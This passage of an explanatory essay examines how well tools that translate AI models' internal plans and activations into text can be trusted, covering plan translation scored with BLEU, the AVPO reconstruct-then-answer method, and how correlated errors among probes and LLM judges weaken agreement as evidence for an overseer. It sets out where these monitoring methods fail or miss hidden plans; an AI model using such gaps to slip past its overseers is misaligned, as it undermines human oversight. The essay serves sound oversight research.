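To test a plan's translation, Barker and Leonetti had the agent carry out the plan and compared the translation with the narrator's account of what happened. They scored the match with BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. Scores stayed high in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and were lower and more variable in a simulated kitchen.

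BLEU can give a high score to a translation with a serious error. If the translation is "the agent will put the knife in the drawer" and the reference is identical except that it ends in "sink", eight of nine words match, as do seven of eight word pairs, six of seven triples and five of six four-word sequences. The score is (8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6)^¼ ≈ 0.86.

A mismatch also has two possible explanations. Either the agent planned to use the drawer and the translation was right, but the agent's world model was wrong, or the plan was for the sink and the translation was wrong. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their test can't tell these cases apart. Two errors could also cancel out and produce a match.

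Barker and Leonetti also ran an experiment that avoids the problem with BLEU. They trained agents entirely inside the learned world model and rewarded them when the translation of their imagined steps contained a goal such as "go to the red key". The agents reached all four goals in the real environment every time, so the translations of those four phrases must have been accurate enough to guide behaviour. However, the setting was a simple grid with the same layout throughout.

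The evidence that training made the plans more translatable is weak. Translation worked about equally well when Barker and Leonetti stopped the translation error from affecting the world model. In the kitchen, letting the error affect the world model seemed to improve the agent's performance on its task rather than the translation.

Somniloquy's designers can control what a translation mentions, but the method does not prove that the translation is right. The designers need a simulator with reliable records and a narrator for each environment. In the grid, the narrator reported only which objects the agent went to and whether it moved. If a household robot's narrator had no phrase for throwing things away, the translation of a plan to throw out someone's letters would omit the most important part.

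### Recovering the text before answering questions

The remaining designs make the reader easier to check without changing the model or its messages. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* presents AVPO, which splits the work of an activation oracle into two steps. One model, the inverter, tries to reconstruct the text that produced an activation. A separate model with fixed weights then answers questions from the reconstruction, without seeing the activation or the original text.

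The guarantee is that anything the answer reveals about the activation must have passed through a text that people can read. Suppose the original text names Carl Reiner as the host of an award ceremony and the answer names someone else. The error came from the inverter if the reconstruction has the wrong name, and from the answering model if it has the right one. With an ordinary oracle, nobody can tell where the information was lost. The reconstruction can still be wrong, and the answering model can still add information that isn't in it.

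The inverter first learned to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. Its developers then had it write several versions of each text and trained it to prefer versions with a higher reward,

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A,

where G and D measure how well the answering model could answer a question about the gist and one about a detail, and A measures the overlap in names and numbers. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version scored about 0.62 on both kinds of question, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 for the best earlier method. These scores may flatter AVPO, because the model that answered and graded the test questions had also supplied the rewards.

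A separate grader scored a harder test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. AVPO invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for the older methods. Reward training didn't produce this improvement, since AVPO's rate was 6% before the training and 10% after. The rates are probably low because the answering model can reply that a text contains no name, whereas the older methods had learned to always give an answer.

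AVPO invented fewer details but didn't get more of them right. It gave the right name 3% of the time and the key medical finding 12% of the time. It got the patient's sex right in 70% of cases, no better than a guess made without the text, while the older methods almost always got it right. Reward training also made the output more repetitive. With a small Qwen model as the inverter, the share of reconstructions that were largely repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 37%.

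The reward reflects what its designers thought worth keeping, which seldom included a patient's sex. The method also aims only to recover the source text. Even a perfect reconstruction adds nothing for an overseer who already has the transcript, and the method can't recover a plan that the model never wrote down.

### When independent readers agree

An overseer could train several readers separately and trust a claim only when they agree. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two readers both accept a false claim as

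p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both readers accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. If the better reader never errs alone, they do so 5% of the time, and the second reader catches none of its mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.28 between probes on different models. At that correlation, both probes would err 2.3% of the time in this example, nearly five times the rate for independent errors. Using probes instead of the models' written answers didn't make the errors more independent, since the correlation between written answers was 0.25. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

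Adding more readers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. If n judges have an average error correlation ρ̄, they provide about as much evidence as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 are worth 10/2.85 ≈ 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation of 0.56 made them worth only 1.4 judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more errors. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average.

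These studies concern judges and probes rather than verbalizers, but there are obvious reasons to expect verbalizers to share mistakes too. Two NLAs for the same model start as copies of it and may be trained on the same Claude summaries. If Claude wrongly described unfinished lists as a sign of planning, both could repeat the error. Retraining with a different random seed would probably add little. When Hossain and colleagues added a judge that differed from an existing one only in its seed, the group gained the equivalent of 0.11 judges.

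Disagreement is also hard to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, and in one case they shared only 30% of their features. Both sets of features may be correct, and so may the different descriptions that the NLA and the oracle gave of the same Gemma activations.

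Gorbett and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds even if the readers' errors are not independent and the overseer doesn't know the correct answers. The overseer gives two readers a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both readers accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for how often they accept the same false claim. The true rate may be higher, because the check can't distinguish two readers that accept only the false claim from two that accept only the true one. Training readers to be consistent makes the check less useful, because most of their remaining errors are then ones it can't detect.

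Agreement between translators is better evidence when they learned from separate sources. Kirsch compared two translators for the same processor, one based on its written manual and the other on a formal model of its instructions. Kirsch notes that such sources are finite and that generating more translators doesn't add to them. An activation has no manual, so the nearest substitutes are a probe trained on labelled examples and a rerun of the model under changed conditions. An overseer can set up either one only after deciding which claim to test.
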